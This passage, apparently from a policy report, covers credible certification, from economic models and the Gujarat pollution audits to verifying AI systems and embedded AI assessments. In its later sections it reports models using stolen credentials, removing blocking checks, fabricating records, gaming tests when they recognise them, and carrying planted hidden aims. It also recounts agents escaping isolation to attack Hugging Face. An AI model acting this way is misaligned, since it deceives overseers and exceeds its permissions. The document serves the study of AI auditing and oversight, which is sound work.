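where $r$ is the interest rate and the bracket is the share of sellers who pay for certification. At 5%, the lowest fee that keeps the certifier honest is about 5.30. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has only half as much future business to lose, and the lowest honest fee rises to about 11.50. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly, because a single certifier can remain credible at a lower price than several can.

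An impatient certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee of 25 to stay honest. At 17% interest per period, 25 is too low, but 29 is enough. The higher fee leaves better products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products and reduces the gain from a false certificate.

Strausz and Lizzeri seem to disagree about competition because they study different problems. Lizzeri asks how much a certifier will choose to reveal, and Strausz asks whether one can resist bribes when buyers expect exact reports. Competition may therefore make reports both more detailed and less honest.

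Strausz's model also explains why sellers hire a certifier instead of building their own reputations. Suppose ten sellers take turns selling one product each. A seller that lies gains as much as one that bribes a certifier, but it risks only its own future sales, and the next is ten periods away. Sellers could sustain their own reputations for honesty only if interest were below about 4% per period. A certifier serving all ten could stay honest at rates up to about 17%, because taking a bribe from one seller risks the business of all ten.

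Bribes can take forms other than cash. Strausz mentions the allegation that the accounting firm Andersen received lucrative extra work from the energy company Enron, whose accounts it falsely approved. In response, a 2002 American law separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose. His objection is weaker if the client can take its consulting work elsewhere after an honest but unfavourable audit, because that income then rewards leniency. His model leaves out this possibility because each seller in its main version comes to the market only once.

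A less exact certificate can reduce the temptation to take bribes. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, study a certifier that gives some good products the same grade as bad ones. Suppose half of all products are good and worth 100, and the rest are worth nothing. If the certifier gives grade A to half of the good products and grade B to everything else, a B product is worth about 33, so its seller would pay at most 67 for a false A, compared with 100 under exact grading. Pollrich and Wagner show that a certifier too impatient to stay honest with exact grades may do so with vaguer ones. A coarse certificate therefore doesn't prove that the certifier is exploiting its monopoly.

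### Shopping for a bond rating

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Dranove and Jin trace the first ones to John Moody in 1909. Investors originally paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mainly charged the borrowers, who can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most favorable.

Publishing only good ratings misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose half of all bonds are sound and each agency judges a bond correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. An unsound bond has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. If borrowers consult two agencies and publish a single good rating whenever they can, about 73% of the bonds with a published good rating are sound. An investor who thinks the borrower consulted only one agency will expect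 80%.

Shopping also pushes agencies to inflate ratings, because an agency that gets paid only when the borrower uses its rating earns nothing if a strict rating drives the borrower away. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) model an agency that weighs the fees from inflated ratings against the damage to its reputation if the bonds default. Some investors in the model take ratings at face value. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when fewer defaults expose them and more investors are trusting. Two agencies can serve investors worse than one in the model, because borrowers can then shop between them.

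*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until Fitch took a substantial share. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch grew more. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting default.

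However, Fitch's growth was not random, and it may have won more business in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and found no relationship between Fitch's share and rating levels once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore suggestive at best.

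*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two 2011 studies that look more directly at who pays. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied two teams at a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

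In 2008 the large rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge up front for ratings. That removes an agency's immediate reason to please the borrower, but a borrower can still pay for a bad rating, leave it unused, and take its next bond to another agency. This shopping for ratings would end only if borrowers published every rating they asked for.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

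The best evidence on seller-pays certification comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1995 farmers sued the state over waste that industries were dumping into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

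The system had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their licence every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

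Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They selected about half the plants at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
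- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges secretly rechecked some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements under both systems.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
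|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have written down figures that looked legal without being suspiciously good. They also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring one.

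The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from firms that audited plants under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at plants under the new system. Better auditors or training cannot explain that difference, because the same firm behaved differently depending on who hired it, how much it earned and whether anyone would check its work.

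Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of this, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the total reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

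The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

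Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect, though other things might have changed that year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with occasional rechecks.

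Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015, and software now makes the assignments. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later the state had still not introduced the on-site rechecks. Officials instead reviewed the audit reports, which may miss an invented number that looks plausible. Nobody has shown that the reform works as well without the rechecks.

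The Gujarat plants were trying to satisfy a regulator rather than customers, who had no obvious reason to pay for a cleaner river when they bought cloth. The experiment is therefore especially relevant to harm to people outside the sale, and its result depended on a regulator with the power to close a factory.

### How certification can hurt good sellers

An honest certificate can still make a market worse. Suppose three kinds of product are equally common.

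| Product | Worth to buyers | Cost to make |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 | 50 |
| Decent | 60 | 50 |
| Poor | 10 | 5 |

Without certification, buyers pay the average worth, about 57, and every seller makes a profit. If a certificate that only excellent products can earn becomes available, excellent sellers buy it and charge 100. The other two kinds are worth 35 on average, which is less than a decent product costs to make, so decent sellers leave and poor products sell for 10. For one product of each kind, the total gain from trade falls from 65 to 55, even if the certificate is free.

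Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find the same kind of collapse in the uncertified part of a market and conclude that such effects, rather than the direct cost of certification, cause most of its harm. A second grade for decent products would prevent the loss here if it cost their sellers less than 10. If it cost more, those sellers couldn't afford to prove their quality and would leave the market, even though an exact test existed.

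A pass can inform buyers better than an exact grade, however, if it persuades more sellers to take part. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, points out that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories usually keep exact test results confidential and publish only a pass. If quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100 and certification costs 40, exact grading attracts only sellers above 80. A pass mark of 50 attracts everyone above it, because a pass raises a product's price from 25 to 75. Buyers' typical error about a product's quality (its standard deviation) is about 21 points under exact grading and 14 with the pass mark.

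### Sellers improve what the certifier measures

A certificate gives sellers a reason to raise their score, which they may be able to do without raising quality. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart surgery. Suppose a surgeon loses 1% of relatively healthy patients and 10% of very ill ones. With 80 healthy patients and 20 ill ones, 2.8% of the surgeon's patients die. Turning away the ill patients reduces the death rate to 1% with no improvement in skill. The states adjust their figures for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment misses.

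David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) found signs of this in *Is More Information Better?* After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated more on healthier patients, costs rose, and outcomes worsened for sicker patients. Nursing homes shifted effort instead of choosing easier patients. Susan Lu (2012) found that after the US government published quality scores for nursing homes, care improved on the scored measures and got worse on unscored ones.

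Sellers may also behave better only during inspections. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. An honest auditor would record an accurate reading that was little evidence of how much the plant polluted during the rest of the year.

### Conditions for credible certification

The Gujarat experiment supports the first four of these conditions as a group, but not individually. The others rest mainly on theory and on less conclusive evidence from markets.

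1. Someone other than the seller chooses the examiner.
2. The fee doesn't depend on the result, and it covers the cost of a proper examination.
3. An independent party repeats some of the examinations, chosen at random and without warning, and inaccurate examiners lose money or work.
4. Someone acts on a bad report, whether a regulator who can impose penalties or buyers who refuse to pay.
5. The examiner's future profits, multiplied by the chance that a false report comes to light, exceed the largest bribe it could receive.
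6. The seller can't hide unfavourable results and publish the rest.
7. The test measures what buyers or other affected people care about, under conditions close enough to ordinary use that a seller can't do well by preparing only for the test.

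## What can an outsider verify about a trained AI system?

Even an honest, well-paid examiner can report only what tests can establish, and some properties of a trained AI model are much easier to test than others. A customer with sample cases can measure a model's accuracy in an afternoon, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has no hidden aims, even with full access to it.

### Performance on a defined task

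Anyone who can use a model can measure how well it performs a defined task, but the score depends on the test set-up as well as the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions, and the model's score reflects how few moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the benchmark published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The foundation also varied how much the model reasoned before acting.

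| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are accurate. The standard-harness column compares models from different developers on equal terms, and the other measures what a model can do with its own developer's tools. A customer who builds his own software around the model may get a result that differs from both.

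Readers can easily compare scores that were measured differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so its lead was still large but about 55 points rather than 92.

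OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but the foundation's later results for Astra support it.

The test questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a solution is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the instructions, which caused many correct solutions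 to fail.

If correct solutions always failed those 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models already scored 80.9%, but part of that score must have come from seeing tasks or their official solutions in training. OpenAI found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

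OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The best model's score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

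Buyers can avoid most of these problems by testing the model on their own unpublished cases, in the software they will use. An outsider who relies on a published score needs to know the harness, the settings, the condition of the questions, and how many versions the developer tried.

### Which model earned the score?

A good score helps a buyer only if the buyer gets the model that was tested. If the developer quietly substitutes a worse one and accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, as in the earlier example, a customer would need to check about 2,200 answers from before the change and another 2,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

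Cryptography offers a more direct check. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in files. Anyone who has the files can calculate a short code from them, called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to construct a different model with the same hash. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

Some computer chips can then attest to what they are running:

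1. The developer publishes the model's hash before the test.
2. The chip that runs the test calculates the hash of the model and software it has loaded. It signs a statement containing these hashes, the hash of the test questions and the score, using a secret key built into the chip.
3. When the developer later serves the model, its chips sign similar statements about what they have loaded. The customer's software compares the hashes with those in the test report.

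A customer could run this check with every request without seeing the weights. It requires the developer to use suitable chips and to trust the test software with its model. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the secret key. A mathematical proof that a model with a given hash produced a given answer would not rely on the chip, but producing one for a large model takes far more computation than running the model.

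Attestation proves where a score came from, but not that the score is meaningful. The chip would sign a result even if the questions were broken or the model had memorised the answers. The developer could also publish the signed result of the best of 27 attempts and omit the other 26, unless it had to register every attempt.

The signed statement also has to cover the harness, the hidden instructions and the rest of the developer's software, since a change in any of these can make answers worse while the weights stay the same. If it does, the customer will know when something has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Attestation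 could show when those assumptions have stopped holding.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it completes $n$ tasks without failing is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

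$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about three million tasks without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million tasks.

The model has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. One that fails on average once in a million tasks has a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure. Even one that fails on average once in ten million has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million tasks in total to support the same claim.

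Checking the results may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If each task takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of the model can finish three million tasks in about three weeks. A person who needed five minutes to check each result would have to work full-time for about 125 years, so the tester has to use an automatic checker. If the checker misses half of all failures, a clean record on $n$ tasks supports an upper limit on the failure rate of $6/n$ rather than $3/n$.

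The tasks also have to be independent and drawn from real conditions of use. A tester who runs the same 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each learns little about other tasks. Suppose a model always fails when a network connection drops halfway through a task, which happens once in every 1,000 real tasks but never in the test. The model could pass all three million tests and still fail in real use a thousand times more often than the tester concluded.

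OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter. One of the company's responses is to have AI agents search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these searches found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can find a failure much sooner than random sampling. But its cases are not a random sample of real use, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and a search that finds nothing sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

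The best evidence on most rare failures therefore still comes from use after release, and an outsider needs the developer's records to count them.

### Behaviour outside tests

Those calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this assumption doubtful.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish records of 413 test sessions from records of 333 real ones. If one record of each kind is picked at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, will rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models scored 76%, and guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that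 Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

Even if a model can recognise a test when asked, it may not consider while working whether it is being tested. Anthropic looks in a model's internal states for signs that it is considering this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the automated behaviour tests, these signs suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that the card includes almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Outsiders can't check this by examining the internal states themselves, because they don't have the model's weights.

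Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six models at OpenAI respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae, the models respected the warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that a model will behave better when it knows it is in a test. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

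Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. When models correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

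People fear that AI models behave better when they know they are being tested, and a small experiment found this effect in one of Anthropic's models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, used a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The post describes its results as very tentative, and they come from a single task.

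If both results are right, nobody can correct test scores by a standard amount, because the OpenAI test made models look worse than they were, while a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make that model look better than it is. Test scores may still rank models correctly, since OpenAI says models that did better in its test also tended to do better in real use. Some differences between models are also very large. The start-up Gray Swan tested models for cheating and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

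But even a ranking can mislead if one model recognises the test and another doesn't. On the benchmark that peralice's group is building, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and the post suggests that the two models may be about equally dishonest in many respects.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, often seems to have little effect on its behaviour. Anthropic judged the effects on Opus 4.8 to be modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer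 intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test. The evaluator could not tell whether the effect was small in this case.

An ordinary customer can repeat the experiment with the extra line, but this doesn't show how a model behaves when it detects no sign of a test. Finding that out requires examining real use after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did with anonymised records that only OpenAI and people it gives access to can see.

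### Hidden aims

A model might also have an aim that it pursues only in certain situations and denies when asked. To study whether auditors could find such an aim, researchers plant one themselves, so that they know the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives and gave other teams different kinds of access to try to discover those objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools for reading its internal states could recover the objective.

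Those tools require the weights. Training data can also help. In an experiment, Lamerton and Roger found that reviewing the data could expose a planted loyalty that auditors mostly missed when they could only question the model. Some planted flaws provably escape any feasible amount of testing inputs and outputs, because they appear only in response to an input that a tester has practically no chance of guessing.

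A larger study gives less reason to think that access to the weights is enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

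| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model that generated many varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that altered the model's internal states to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best method needed no access to the model's internal workings. Tools that did need it helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but gave little or no benefit with the others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit, because the investigator used the tool too little or couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise. The investigator was a relatively small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable one might do better.

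Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds 58% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit uses conversation alone, the chance falls only to 6.7%. Real audits would probably be less informative, because nobody could confirm which of the ten guesses was right. It's also unknown whether an aim that arose by accident in training would be easier or harder to find than one that researchers planted.

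### What deeper access could add

Optimists expect interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to make more of these properties verifiable. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an example they can cite, from Anthropic's work on that earlier model. Researchers found internal patterns that seemed to represent that a test was artificial, and suppressed them. The model then talked much less about being tested and in some cases misbehaved more often, but it still behaved at least as well as the Claude models before it. Someone who could only converse with the model would have known that its good behaviour was suspect, but not how much of it would remain once those patterns were suppressed.

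The researchers can't be sure that this method suppressed everything the model used to recognise the test, and altering a model's internal states may change its behaviour in other ways. The method is still an advance, because it replaces a general doubt about test results with an estimate that another examiner with access to the weights could check.

Better AI also helps examiners. OpenAI says models can now inspect benchmark tasks at a depth that used to be too expensive, and its agents found many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. The investigator in *AuditBench* was an AI model, which made it practical to run hundreds of audits with each tool.

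Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance an audit could provide. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors need more confidential information and rely less on the company's claims. The fourth would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither it nor the third is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Some benefits of deeper access don't depend on progress in interpretability. An auditor who can read a developer's records and interview its staff can find out how many versions it tested, whether the test questions were in the training data, and which failures users reported after release. Financial auditors have long checked facts of this kind, and they can count a company's inventory without understanding how its products work.

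## Do today's outside assessments of AI developers work as certification?

Outside assessments of AI developers do not yet work as certification, though assessors have found faults that the developers had missed. In 2026 a few assessors moved from testing models over the internet to working inside the companies, where they can read records and question staff. But the developers still choose their assessors and decide most of what they may examine, and no outside body routinely checks the assessors' work.

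### Tests through an external interface

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, which lets them send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but a reader still can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved an unfavourable finding.

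Outside testers also can't see through an API how a developer uses its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the risks depend on this internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment inside OpenAI. An outside tester can discover that a model tries to get past restrictions, but can't examine the developer's restrictions or find out whether anyone was watching.

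### The first two embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. American inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first such assessment of a leading AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses.

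This is good evidence that an outsider can find weaknesses a company's own staff have missed, even in a short time. But the assessment covered only some of the monitoring systems, and a list of discovered weaknesses doesn't show how many remain.

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents went on to join the attack, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) also recounts. In its August 2026 report, METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was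 scored, not to steal the answers.

Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The message count is therefore more reliable than the judgement about motive, because a person can check the count against the logs.

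### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down and let outsiders confirm that they were doing so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI, which he runs.

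Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company. It doesn't own or govern them, they do no other significant business with it, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they can say publicly where they disagree.
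- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only for narrow reasons such as security or customers' privacy.
- The company can't retaliate over an unflattering report, and evaluators have funding that will survive one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

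Several signatories work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, or that sell insurance and certificates for them, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These organisations stand to gain if embedded assessment becomes normal, although some of the conditions would restrict the business they can do.

Other specialists doubt that anyone can stay independent inside the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk there and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are now almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless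 to them as none. If he is right on both points, evaluators can't avoid the friendships without losing their best source of information. Replacing the evaluators every year or two might help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports which of them are paid.

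| Assessor | What it will examine | Paid by OpenAI? | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Yes | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Yes | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks | No, but it may accept computing credits | Its findings, after redactions |
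| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and what they miss | No, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A report on released models only, after redactions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, with a longer visit planned for 2027. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two sides had not agreed on the scope.

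The terms give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can redact confidential material from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to reveal what access the team requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then be suspicious of a refusal, as diners might be of a missing hygiene grade, although OpenAI may sometimes have a good security reason to refuse. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly.

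The restrictions are substantial, however. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found a dangerous fault in one, it could tell the board committee but not the public. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

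An employee who knows about a problem therefore can't easily raise it in private. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The newsletter thezvi says the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, and suggests that the firings, justified or not, may discourage others from talking.

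### Is this employee-like access?

Critics say that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers and previously OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mother Jones makes similar criticisms and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

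OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This reasonably explains why the programme started small, but it doesn't answer the charge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

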